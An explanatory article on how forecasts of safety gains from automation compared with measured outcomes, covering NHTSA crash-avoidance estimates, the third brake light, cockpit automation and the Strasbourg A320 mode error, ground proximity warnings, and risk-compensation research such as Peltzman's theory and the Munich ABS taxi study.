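# Did automation make things safer? The track record of forecasts, from autopilots to AI

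## How a safety forecast is made and checked

Automation means that a machine does part or all of a task that a person did before. The machine may assist the person, as when a car brakes for a driver who has looked away, or replace them, as when a car carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. The people who build, sell and regulate such machines often predict that the task will become safer. A safety forecast is such a prediction, made before the machine is widely used, that names the harm automation will reduce, with or without a number. The realized effect is the change in harm in ordinary use, compared with similar use without the automation. Comparing forecasts with realized effects shows how often they agreed and how far apart they were when they did not, which helps in judging current claims that AI systems will cut road deaths or missed cancers.

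### The forecast as a product

Most numerical forecasts of this kind are a multiplication. The forecaster starts with the target harm, meaning the accidents or injuries that the device could in principle prevent. For automatic braking these are mainly rear-end crashes. Next comes effectiveness, the percentage by which the device reduces its target harm, and then the share of users who have the device and keep it on:

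harm prevented = target harm × effectiveness × share who have it × share who keep it on

*Preliminary Assessment of Crash Avoidance Systems Benefits* (1996), by a working group at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, applied this formula to crash-avoidance devices that were not yet in wide use. One of these devices warns drivers of rear-end crashes. The group counted 1.66 million such crashes in police records for 1994 and excluded those that a warning could not affect, such as crashes by drunk drivers, which left 1.547 million. It calculated effectiveness as one minus the ratio of the crash probability with the system to the probability without it. It estimated both probabilities with a computer simulation that repeatedly drew random reaction times and following distances and counted the collisions. The system prevented 42 percent of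 simulated crashes when the car ahead was braking and 75 percent when it was standing still. Weighted by how common the two situations are, these figures average 51 percent, or about 791,000 crashes prevented a year.

The group set the last two factors at 100 percent, which assumes that every car has the system and every driver uses and obeys it. It ignored false alarms and assumed that drivers would not take more risk because they felt safer (risk compensation), an assumption NHTSA itself called optimistic. Pages of caveats follow, including that the buyers might be careful drivers who seldom crash anyway. The 791,000 figure is therefore close to a best case.

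Suppose a region has 3,000 rear-end crashes a year and a forecaster expects a new device to prevent 40 percent of them. The table uses these invented figures to show how much each factor can matter. Each row keeps the corrections above it and adds one more.

| What turns out to be true | Calculation | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast: every car has the device, always on | 3,000 × 40% | 1,200 |
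| Half of cars have it, and 80% of their drivers leave it on | 3,000 × 40% × 50% × 80% | 480 |
| Only 2,000 of the crashes are of a kind it can affect | 2,000 × 40% × 50% × 80% | 320 |
| It prevents 20% of those, not 40% | 2,000 × 20% × 50% × 80% | 160 |
| It causes 100 crashes of a new kind, by braking for no reason | 160 − 100 | 60 |

The figure fell from 1,200 to 60 even though no single factor was wrong by more than two and a half times. The last row is the easiest for forecasters to leave out because it isn't part of the multiplication.

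Readers often mistake target harm, the harm a system could address, for the harm it is forecast to prevent. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, NHTSA estimated that 90 percent of fatal crashes between vehicles and pedestrians were of types that pedestrian-detecting brakes and warnings could address. The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary *Pedestrian Crash Avoidance/Mitigation Systems* (2017) forecast that such systems would prevent "up to 24 percent" of fatal crashes.

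Forecasts also need to distinguish effectiveness from total benefit. In the conference paper *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane treats effectiveness as a percentage and total benefit as a number of lives, which depends on how many vehicles have the technology and how many miles they travel. A device can work as well as its maker promised and still save few people for a decade, because old cars are replaced slowly. AAA's *Examining Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies In Uncertain Future* (2023) calls for realistic expectations about both the size and the timing of the benefit.

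### What a forecast rests on

The weakest basis for an effectiveness figure is an engineering argument, such as the claim that a device will prevent crashes because it monitors the road and the drivers who crash were not watching it. NHTSA's 1996 group had little more than this for its lane-change warning. It combined reliability theory with guesses about how drivers would divide the checking between themselves and the device. The estimated effectiveness ranged from 8 to 68 percent depending on the guess, and the group's best estimate was 47 percent.

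Test-track and laboratory studies do include people, but usually only a few and for a short time. The reaction times used in the rear-end forecast came from two groups of eight people aged 18 to 24 in a driving simulator, and the forecasters applied them to the whole population. Laboratory results do not always hold on the road. Experiments suggested that LED brake lamps, which light up faster than bulbs, would prevent more rear-end collisions, but NHTSA's overall analysis of crash records from before and after car models switched to them did not support this.

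Small field trials in real traffic and early accident records from real customers are much better evidence than a simulator. However, they cover a period when the device is still new and rare, so there are few accidents to count.

The forecaster's interests also matter. A seller gains from forecasting a large safety benefit. A regulator can have a similar incentive because it has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, although US agencies must also re-examine their rules after some years in force. Independent researchers have less at stake in the result, but they often depend on sellers or regulators for data.

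### How people measure the outcome

Engineers call the forecast a prospective assessment and the later measurement a retrospective one. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a technical report from the international standards body, sets out methods for both. The best retrospective design is the randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the device, so other changes during the trial, such as weather or policing, affect both groups alike. The World Road Association's *Evaluating Road Safety Infrastructure Interventions* calls this the gold standard but says it is very rare for road works, mainly because nobody wants to leave a dangerous site untreated for an experiment.

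The simplest alternative is to compare the periods before and after a change, but this is also the most misleading. Agencies usually treat the places with the worst recent records. Those records are partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat, so accidents tend to fall the next year whether or not anyone does anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the Federal Highway Administration warns that it makes treatments look better than they are. PIARC's *Road Safety Manual* estimates its size from the interval between choosing a site and starting work, when the treatment cannot yet have caused any fall in crashes. New road surfaces appeared to cut wet-road crashes by 67 percent, but regression to the mean accounted for 40 of those percentage points and the surfaces for only 27. For mini-roundabouts, the correction was only 3 points out of 68. Comparing treated sites with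 similar untreated ones helps to remove outside influences but does not fully correct for luck.

Devices in cars pose another difficulty because police files record crashes but not miles driven. The induced exposure method gets round this by comparing the crashes a device is meant to prevent with crashes it should not affect. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) used it to test whether an extra brake light kept cars from being hit from behind. The study compared rear impacts with all other crashes of the same cars and checked whether the proportion was lower in cars with the lamp. The result depends heavily on which cars are compared. In Florida's 1987 records, cars of model year 1986, which had the lamp, showed 7 percent fewer rear impacts relative to other crashes than 1985 cars, but 20 percent more than 1980 cars. Rear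 impacts make up a smaller share of crashes as cars get older, so the analyst has to correct for age.

Insurance claims are a second source, and they include crashes that police never record. *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps* (Farmer, 1996) used claims to compare 1985 and 1986 cars over six years.

One kind of accident can become less common without total harm falling. A driver who brakes in time may be hit by the next car, and NHTSA's 1996 estimates left such chain reactions out. Induced exposure can also overstate a device's benefit, because if the device causes more of the "other" crashes, the proportion of target crashes falls. A device may also prevent many crashes but few deaths. Kahane's full report, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2015), states that side marker lamps, the small lights that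 make a car visible from the side at night, cut night-time collisions at an angle by about 17 percent, and those with injuries by 21 percent, but had little effect on fatal ones. In many of the fatal collisions, drivers were going too fast to see the dim lamps in time or were too drunk to notice them.

### The third brake light

The third brake light, the red lamp at the center of a car's rear, usually at window height, has an unusually complete record from forecast to outcome. It is not automation, since it lights when a driver presses the pedal and the driver behind still has to react.

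Early trials of new rear lights found large reductions in rear-end collisions. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (1974) reported that San Francisco taxis with an amber deceleration light had 60.6 percent fewer rear-end collisions per mile than a control group. NHTSA then tested several rear-light designs on 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, and the single center lamp did well, according to *Rear Guard* (1989) in TR News. A larger trial then tracked 5,400 telephone-company cars, half of them with the lamp, over 55 million miles. *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions by a High-Mounted Auxiliary Stoplamp* (1981) reported that the cars with the lamp had 53 percent fewer relevant rear-end impacts. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found a similar reduction among taxis in New York.

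"Relevant" is the word to watch. It means crashes in which the car in front was braking, about two-thirds of all rear-end crashes. A cut of 48 to 54 percent in relevant crashes is therefore a cut of about 35 percent in rear-end crashes of every kind. NHTSA rounded this down to 33 percent in its 1983 forecast and required the lamp on new cars from September 1985. Kahane and Hertz give the sequel, all of it as a share of all rear-end crashes:

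| Evidence | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Three fleet trials | late 1970s on | 34–36% |
| NHTSA's first evaluation | summer 1986 | 15% |
| NHTSA's second evaluation | 1987 | 11.3% |
| Kahane and Hertz, eight states | 1987 | 8.5% |
| Kahane and Hertz, eight states | 1989–95 | 4.3% |

The margin of error on the last figure runs from 2.9 to 5.8 percent. Farmer had found 5 percent in insurance claims for 1986 to 1991, and Bar-Gera and Schechtman (2005), in *The Effect of Center High Mounted Stop Lamp (CHMSL) on Rear-End Accidents*, estimated an effect in Israel similar to the latest American estimates. The long-term figure is therefore reliable, and the forecast was nearly eight times too high. Mortimer (1999), in *The High Mounted Brake Lamp*, sets an expected 50 percent against a measured 4, but this does not show a twelvefold error, because the 50 refers to relevant crashes and the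 4 to all crashes.

The usual explanation for the shrinking effect is that drivers got used to the lamp. In the trials, only a few thousand cars had it, and its novelty startled people into paying attention. By the 1990s it was commonplace. Kahane considers the decline consistent with this explanation, and the drop from 8.5 to 4.3 percent between 1987 and 1989 is good evidence for it, because the data and the method stayed the same.

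It is harder to say how much fading novelty contributed to the earlier and much larger drop, from 35 percent to 8.5. Most cars still lacked the lamp in 1987, but owners had bought some four million kits to add one, and a driver in traffic would have seen it every day. The source of the crash data had also changed, from participants' reports in the trials to police reports afterwards. The trials included only about a hundred rear-ended cars with the lamp. NHTSA's figure of 11.3 percent for 1987 was too high because the agency had overcorrected for the age of the cars, which explains some of the apparent decline. The eight-state data show only 5.1 percent for 1986, less than in the following year, which does not fit with fading novelty. Mortimer blames the original research, which in his view had little evidence for mounting the lamp high and no valid theory of how drivers behave. A seller's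 interest does not explain the gap, because a regulator and an insurers' institute ran separate trials with proper control groups and their results agreed.

NHTSA's forecast was far off as a percentage, but it underestimated the number of injuries the lamp would prevent. In 1983 the agency expected the lamp to prevent 40,000 injuries and $434 million in damage a year. It had been deliberately cautious about everything except effectiveness, and it did not apply the 33 percent figure to injuries. Kahane and Hertz later put the annual benefit at 58,000 to 70,000 injuries prevented and $655 million saved, in 1994 dollars and with light trucks included, against a cost of $206 million.

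### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters can check a new forecast against how similar forecasts turned out. The reference class is the set of past cases that the forecaster judges similar enough to be informative. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, for example how often the actual effect was at least half the forecast effect.

Choosing the reference class is the hard part, as another NHTSA rule shows. In the 1980s researchers put reflective tape on 1,910 heavy trailers and left 1,910 without. The taped trailers had 21 percent fewer side and rear impacts in the dark and 16 percent fewer in daylight. By 1989 it was clear that the third brake light was having only about a third of the effect found in its trials, and the same discount would have cut the tape's 21 percent to 7. NHTSA instead forecast a reduction of 15 to 25 percent in the dark and, as a precaution,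 none in daylight. Kahane reports a measured reduction of 29 percent in the dark and no significant change in daylight. The tape probably held up better because it reveals a trailer that would otherwise stay almost invisible until too late, while a third brake light adds to two lamps that the driver behind can already see. Yet both could be classed as lighting improvements supported by a good fleet trial. A class of one case gives a poor base rate, but enlarging the class usually means including cases that are less like the new one.

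## Autopilots and airliner cockpits, 1930s to 1990s

Airliner pilots handed over their work to machines in stages, starting with the most monotonous part. The autopilots of the 1930s used gyroscopes to keep an aircraft level and on a steady heading, which spared crews hours of hand-flying. Pilots still navigated, set the engine power and landed. Later autopilots could follow radio beams, and in June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight. Autothrottles took over engine power. From the early 1980s, flight management computers did much of the navigation. The crew types in a route, and the computer directs the autopilot after calculating the path, height and speed.

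Wiener and Curry (1980), working at NASA, described flying as a set of nested loops in *Flight-Deck Automation*. A machine has to handle the innermost loop because it needs corrections faster than a person can make, such as damping the rolling wobble that pilots call Dutch roll. The next loop is steering, then navigation, and the outermost is occasional decisions, such as where to land if the destination closes. Designers agreed about the inner loops but disagreed about landing in poor visibility, where the work is fast and leaves little room for error.

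### What people expected

In the 1960s some engineers wanted the pilot to keep flying the approach, with the instruments projected into the pilot's view of the runway. Others wanted the autopilot to fly all the way down without the pilots touching the controls, because they thought a pilot who intervened could only add error. The second view became the general hope for cockpit automation. Investigators attributed more than half of aircraft accidents to human error, and Wiener and Curry wrote that this tempted designers to "automate human error out of the system."

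Safety was one of several aims of cockpit automation. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, the makers of digital cockpits wanted to reduce pilots' workload, make flying more accurate and let wide-bodied aircraft operate without a flight engineer. A team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, later reviewed these cockpits. Its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), lists lower workload, added capability and fuel economy as typical objectives, and adds that safety "also stood to benefit."

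The safety forecast was that accidents would become rarer and that human error would largely disappear as a cause, but none of these statements includes an estimate of how many accidents automation would prevent. Forecasts about fuel were far more exact. Wiener and Curry cite an analysis of one large US airline in which a 3 percent fuel saving would raise profits by 23 percent. They also cite a review of 12 fuel-saving methods, most of them needing some automation, that put the possible saving at up to 12 percent.

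### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates below are ten-year averages per million flights. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if it killed or seriously injured anyone, and leaves out sabotage, terrorism and military action.

| Generation and first year | What the cockpit added | Fatal accidents | Aircraft lost | Ten years ending |
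|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jets, 1952 | Dials and simple autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 | about 1981 |
| Integrated-autopilot jets, 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 | about 2008 |
| Glass-cockpit jets, 1980 | Screens, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| Fly-by-wire jets, 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

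The fatal accident rate of the newest jets is about a sixtieth of the rate for the early ones, but the table compares different decades as well as different cockpits. Engines became more reliable over the same period, and radar and radio landing aids spread to more airports. In the 1980s airlines made training in crew resource management standard, teaching pilots to share work and challenge each other's mistakes. Airbus itself credits regulation, training and safety culture with a notable part of the improvement.

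The timing also suggests that computers did not cause most of the improvement in safety. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds that fatal accident rates fell dramatically in the first decade of jet travel, before flight management computers existed. Progress slowed as the new cockpits arrived. The FAA team wrote in 1996 that the worldwide rate had stayed at about 2 to 3 accidents per million departures for 20 years. This was partly because airlines replace aircraft slowly. Jets of the 1964 generation still made more than a million flights in 2008.

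Comparing glass-cockpit and fly-by-wire jets over the same ten years removes the difference in era, and the fly-by-wire accident rate is still about 70 percent lower. However, the two groups also differ in age and use. All three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 involved glass-cockpit jets. A regional jet and a military helicopter collided, a freighter veered off a runway and killed two people in a vehicle, and another freighter crashed on takeoff. Boeing gives the freighters' ages as 32 and 34 years and reports that an engine had come off the one that crashed on takeoff. More cockpit automation would not have prevented that failure. Airbus also left out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, a fly-by-wire jet, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the accident. Airbus has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of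 all fly-by-wire flights in 2025.

Accidents of the kind a device is meant to prevent are better evidence of whether it works. In a fly-by-wire jet, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which limit how far the aircraft can pitch or bank and help prevent a stall. These limits should mainly prevent loss of control in flight. Airbus reports that fatal loss-of-control accidents are 91 percent rarer in fly-by-wire jets than in glass-cockpit jets, while fatal runway excursions, in which the aircraft leaves the runway, are only 60 percent rarer. The larger reduction in loss-of-control accidents suggests that the limits work, by the same reasoning as induced exposure.

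The 91 percent figure probably overstates their effect, because it averages over each generation's whole service life, and the glass-cockpit jets did more of their flying in the 1980s and 1990s, when flying was more dangerous. Fly-by-wire jets had no fatal loss-of-control accident in the ten years to 2025, but that period excludes the loss of Air France 447 in 2009.

### Ground proximity warning

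A ground proximity warning system leaves the flying to the pilots and alerts them to one danger, controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew unknowingly flies a working aircraft into the ground. The system combines the aircraft's height above the ground, measured by radio, with data such as its speed, and sounds an alarm if a collision is likely.

The US made the system compulsory for large airliners after a Boeing 727 crashed into high ground near Washington in December 1974. Airlines installed it between mid-1974 and the end of 1976. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a study of a later accident, gives the American record:

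| Period | Terrain crashes of US airliners |
|---|---|
| Five years before 1975 | 2.8 a year on average |
| 1975 | 0 |
| 1976 and 1977 | 2 each year |
| 1978 | 1 |
| 1979 to 1989 | 3 in all (one in 1985, two in 1989) |

In the 13 years from 1977 to 1989, with the fleet equipped, there were six such crashes. The yearly number fell by more than 80 percent while air traffic was growing. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and because the rule followed a bad crash, some of the fall could be regression to the mean. But the baseline covers five years and the improvement lasted for more than a decade, so luck can explain only a little of it. American controllers also adapted their procedures to the system, which accounts for part of the fall. In 64 confidential pilot reports of alerts between 1983 and 1991, at least 35 crews said that the warning had prevented an accident.

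France made the opposite forecast. Its flight test center tried the system in 1975, got many false alarms and concluded that the safety gain was smaller than American studies indicated. In 1977 the government told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets aviation standards, that it should at most recommend the system. ICAO made it a standard in 1979 anyway. Terrain crashes are so rare that a trial of a few aircraft would almost certainly include none for the system to prevent, so the French testers could count false alarms but couldn't measure the safety benefit.

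The original system measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it could give only a late warning of a steep mountain ahead. From the late 1990s, an enhanced version, the terrain awareness and warning system, compared the aircraft's position with a stored map to detect terrain ahead. Airbus reports that the worldwide rate of fatal terrain crashes fell by 94 percent over the last 20 years, while the share of flights with both this equipment and a flight management computer rose from 68 to 99 percent. The share without both therefore fell from 32 to 1 percent, a drop of 97 percent. The two declines would be this similar if nearly all terrain crashes happened to aircraft that lacked the equipment. But those aircraft were older and may have flown more often for airlines with other weaknesses. The figures also combine the effects of the warning and the better navigation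 that came with it.

### The failures nobody had counted

Wiener and Curry thought that autopilots had improved safety margins and that ground proximity warning systems had dramatically reduced crashes into terrain. But they rejected the assumption that automation removes human error, and they used accidents and incidents to explain why.

People still have to set the machine up. One crew entered a northern latitude instead of a southern one when giving the navigation computer its starting position. Neither the crew nor the computer detected the mistake until after takeoff, and the aircraft had to turn back.

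Automation can also cause the mistake it was meant to prevent. Some propeller aircraft had a device that sensed when an engine lost power during takeoff and turned its propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag. It was designed to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a Swift Aire flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, and people died.

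Pilots may also believe a false warning or ignore a true one. The crew of a DC-9 at Denver abandoned a takeoff because of a false stall warning and ran off the runway. Another captain landed 61 knots too fast after three ground proximity alerts and overran the runway. The number of alerts, 188 on a Boeing 707 and 455 on a 747, made these problems harder to manage.

Automation can also fail too subtly for the crew to notice. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were preoccupied with a faulty landing gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades. Wiener and Curry suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous kind. Crews stay ready for bad equipment to fail, and they rarely need to step in when equipment is excellent. Moderately reliable equipment works often enough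 that crews trust it more than they should.

Wiener and Curry also suggested that cockpit automation might already have passed its best point. Later accident rates do not support this, since the more automated jets that followed had better records. Wiener and Curry's individual warnings held up better, but they rest on selected cases, which do not show how common each failure was.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) developed observations like these into a general argument. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but drew some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable try to remove them, but that designers also make errors and leave operators whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

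Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use, and an operator who steps in after something has gone wrong needs more skill than normal running requires. The operator also needs to know what the system is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its behavior, but someone responding to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation.

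Monitoring an automated system is no easier, because experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The problem is deeper if the computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, because the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

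Bainbridge also worried that later operators of automated plants would lack the manual skills of the first ones, who had once run the plants by hand. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

The paper offers little data and relies mainly on reasoning. Its argument is compatible with a falling accident rate, because automation can prevent most emergencies and still leave the crew less prepared for the ones that remain. Airlines can counter the effect with simulator training, and Wiener and Curry had noticed pilots switching off the autopilot to stay in practice. In 1980 they knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a factor, although later crashes revived the question.

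### Mode error at Strasbourg

A modern autopilot can respond to the same instruction in several ways, depending on its mode. A mode error is acting as if an automated system were in one mode when it is in another. The deadliest probable mode error in France happened on January 20, 1992, on an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg with 96 people aboard.

The pilots had planned to use a runway approach with a radio beam that marks the correct slope down. Controllers warned that this would mean a delay, so the crew accepted an approach to the other end of the runway, where beacons gave direction and distance but no slope. The pilots had to set the descent themselves. The FAA's study of the accident describes what probably followed:

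1. The captain noted that the approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.
2. One knob and one small window on the autopilot panel served two modes. In angle mode, the window showed "-3.3" for a descent of 3.3 degrees. In vertical speed mode, it showed "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.
3. The crew probably entered the number while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. A label near the number showed the mode, and neither pilot reacted to it.
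4. The aircraft left 5,000 feet and descended at 3,300 feet per minute. According to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, the normal rate was 800.
5. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. After about 30 seconds the captain remarked that they needed to watch the descent.
6. About 15 seconds later the aircraft hit a mountain at 2,620 feet. It should have been at about 4,300.

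Eighty-seven people died. Air Inter had taken part in the French trials of a ground proximity warning system but had not fitted it to its aircraft, so the crew had no such alarm.

The investigators could not prove the mode error, but they called a mistake of this kind quite probable and a fault in the autopilot panel very improbable. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) records that the captain had reported an unexplained descent of 5,000 feet per minute in another A320 seven weeks earlier, and that only 162 of the captain's 8,806 flying hours were on the A320. There were also problems beyond the autopilot panel. The two pilots had never met before that day, communicated poorly and left out required checks.

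Even so, Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* reports the investigators' view that the design tended to make certain errors more likely. Later A320 displays show "-3300" in vertical speed mode. A misread autopilot setting was enough to make the aircraft descend that fast, whereas a pilot flying by hand would have had to push the nose down and hold it there.

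### What the FAA team found in 1996

The FAA set up its team after another Airbus, an A300-600, crashed at Nagoya in Japan on April 26, 1994, killing 264 people. The crew and the autopilot had been making opposing control inputs. The team examined modern jets from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It read accident reports, research and pilots' confidential reports, and met with airlines, manufacturers and pilots' unions, but ran no experiments of its own.

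The FAA team concluded that highly automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. It found that the new cockpits had reduced or eliminated some crew errors and introduced others. The team encountered concern about mode awareness for every aircraft type it examined. Pilots often asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

The team traced this confusion to several features of the design. Mode labels were small abbreviations that competed with more eye-catching displays. Some modes changed without pilot action. In September 1994 an A310 near Paris exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, which triggered a mode change that contributed to a stall. Manufacturers used different names for similar modes, so habits from one aircraft could mislead a pilot in another. There were also too many modes, including at least five for descending.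 No airline that commented used them all, but each mode existed because some airline had wanted it.

The FAA team criticized the argument that a design must be safe because it has not yet caused an accident. Accidents are too rare to reveal most weaknesses, so the team urged the industry to study errors and near misses as well. It made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1997), the record of the UK Parliament. NASA had published guidelines for "human-centered" automation five years before the team's report, in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991). The team remarked that people readily accepted the principle but found it much harder to agree on how to apply it.

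### The net effect

The claim that automation would remove human error was wrong. In 1996 the FAA team reported that accident statistics still listed the crew as a primary contributor in more than 60 percent of accidents involving large airliners. In 1980 Wiener and Curry had attributed more than half of accidents to human error of all kinds. The definitions differ, and a share can stay high while the number of accidents falls, but crew error clearly persisted.

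The claim that flying would become safer was very probably right. Accident rates fell even though they include the crashes that automation helped to cause. It is less certain how much of the fall was due to automation. The evidence is strongest for ground proximity warning, which was designed to prevent one type of accident that became clearly less common after it was installed. The evidence is fairly good for fly-by-wire limits, although the published percentages probably overstate their effect. Comparing accident rates across aircraft generations cannot isolate the effect of autopilots, automatic landing or flight management computers, because each arrived along with other improvements and no airline ran a comparable fleet without it.

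## Risk compensation: the theory and its tests since 1975

Wiener and Curry worried mostly about pilots who misread a machine or trusted it too much. In the 1970s, economists and psychologists who studied road safety raised the possibility that people who understand a safety measure well might use it to take more risk. A driver with better brakes can follow the next car more closely, which makes the trip quicker but gives up part of the safety gain that engineers forecast. This is called risk compensation, and NHTSA assumed in its 1996 forecasts that it would not happen.

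### Peltzman's argument

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windshield, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20 percent higher without this equipment.

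The economist Sam Peltzman objected that such estimates ignored how drivers would respond to the rules. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that the rules had reduced the losses from an accident and so stimulated "an off-setting series of driver responses." The economists Lester Lave and Warren Weber had suggested something similar in 1970, but Peltzman tested the idea rigorously.

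Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, give a simple version of the model. A driver chooses a speed, and whether to buy a device such as an airbag, so as to maximize:

income + value of speed − (chance of an injury crash × cost of that crash) − price of the device

An airbag makes a crash less harmful to the driver, who may respond by driving faster. Suppose that on a trip of fixed length at speed s, the driver's time costs c/s, the chance of a crash is ks², and a crash costs the driver L. The total expected cost, c/s + kLs², is lowest when s³ = c/(2kL). If an airbag halves L, the best speed rises by 26 percent, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26, and crashes become 59 percent more likely. The driver's expected loss from crashes falls by 21 percent, whereas an engineer who assumed an unchanged speed would have forecast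 a fall of 50 percent.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. A driver stuck in traffic cannot speed up and so keeps the full 50 percent benefit. If every extra mile per hour were worth the same to the driver, halving L would double both the speed and the expected loss. Winston and colleagues therefore conclude that the theory cannot predict whether drivers end up safer and that this has to be measured.

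The model does give a reason to look at harm to pedestrians, whom airbags don't protect. In this example, they face 59 percent more crashes and no less harm in each. Peltzman reported a similar pattern in US road deaths: the regulations saved some people inside cars, but more people outside them died, and the total did not fall. The economics blog post *What Peltzman Found* (Cafe Hayek, 2006) describes the question as whether the increase in accidents outweighs the reduction in harm per accident.

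Other researchers read the same period differently. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also used figures over time and found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. All such analyses need an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules, and a modest change in that estimate can make the offset appear or disappear. National totals also cannot show whether the people driving more dangerously were the ones with the new equipment.

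### Measuring the offset

Leonard Evans, a researcher at General Motors, put driver responses on a single scale, and Science Serving Society, a website about Evans's books, presents the approach. In its simplest form:

realized effect = expected effect × (1 + f)

The expected effect is what engineers calculate assuming that nobody changes how they drive, and f is the drivers' response. The Flemish road safety research center Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) asks what would happen to deaths if airbags reduced the risk of injury in a crash by 25 percent. The table applies that percentage to an invented region with 1,000 injuries a year.

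| Drivers' response | f | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No offset | 0 | 250 |
| Partial offset | −0.4 | 150 |
| Full offset | −1 | 0 |
| More than full offset | −1.2 | −50, meaning 50 extra |
| Drivers become more careful | +0.2 | 300 |

A disappointing result gives a reliable estimate of f only if the engineers' figure was right. If airbags really reduce injuries by 15 percent when nobody changes their driving, the region prevents 150 injuries with no offset, and an analyst who trusted the engineers' 25 percent would wrongly infer an f of −0.4. The third brake light fell short of its forecast by much more than this, and the shortfall was explained without reckless driving. Good tests of risk compensation therefore measure changes in how people drive as well as missing benefits.

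### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size. In 1982 Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed a stronger theory called risk homeostasis. Wilde compared people to thermostats. In his theory, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they expect to gain and lose by being cautious or bold, and they adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it. Better brakes or wider roads make the perceived risk fall below the target, so drivers speed up or pay less attention until it rises again. On this theory, only changing the target, for example by rewarding people for driving without accidents, can reduce accidents for long.

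This amounts to a forecast that f will settle at −1 for every purely technical safety measure. It is wrong if a device that doesn't change people's motives reduces total accident losses and keeps them down. Peltzman's weaker forecast is wrong if people who have a device, know about it and could benefit from it drive as they did before.

### The Munich taxi experiment

ABS was a good test of homeostasis. It lets a driver brake hard and still steer, and it had done well on test tracks. Evans cites a study of German crash records that forecast 10 to 15 percent fewer severe crashes if every car had it. In the early 1980s, ABS was still uncommon enough that researchers could compare cars with and without it.

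Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, hypothesized from Wilde's theory that ABS would not reduce accidents, because it does not change how much risk drivers accept. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983.

Cabs with and without ABS had about the same overall accident rate, but those with ABS had fewer accidents of some types and more of others.

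The researchers then recorded the drivers' acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Observers rode as ordinary passengers without knowing which cabs had ABS, and the drivers did not know that anyone was rating them. The observers noted that drivers of cabs with ABS cornered more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much ABS protected them in certain conditions.

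This is the best single piece of evidence for a large offset, because it combines random assignment with a visible change in driving. But the researchers observed the driving only after the period covered by the accident data, so the ratings do not directly explain those accidents. Some of the added crashes may also have happened without riskier driving, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans estimated from American records that other vehicles hit ABS cars from behind more often on wet roads.

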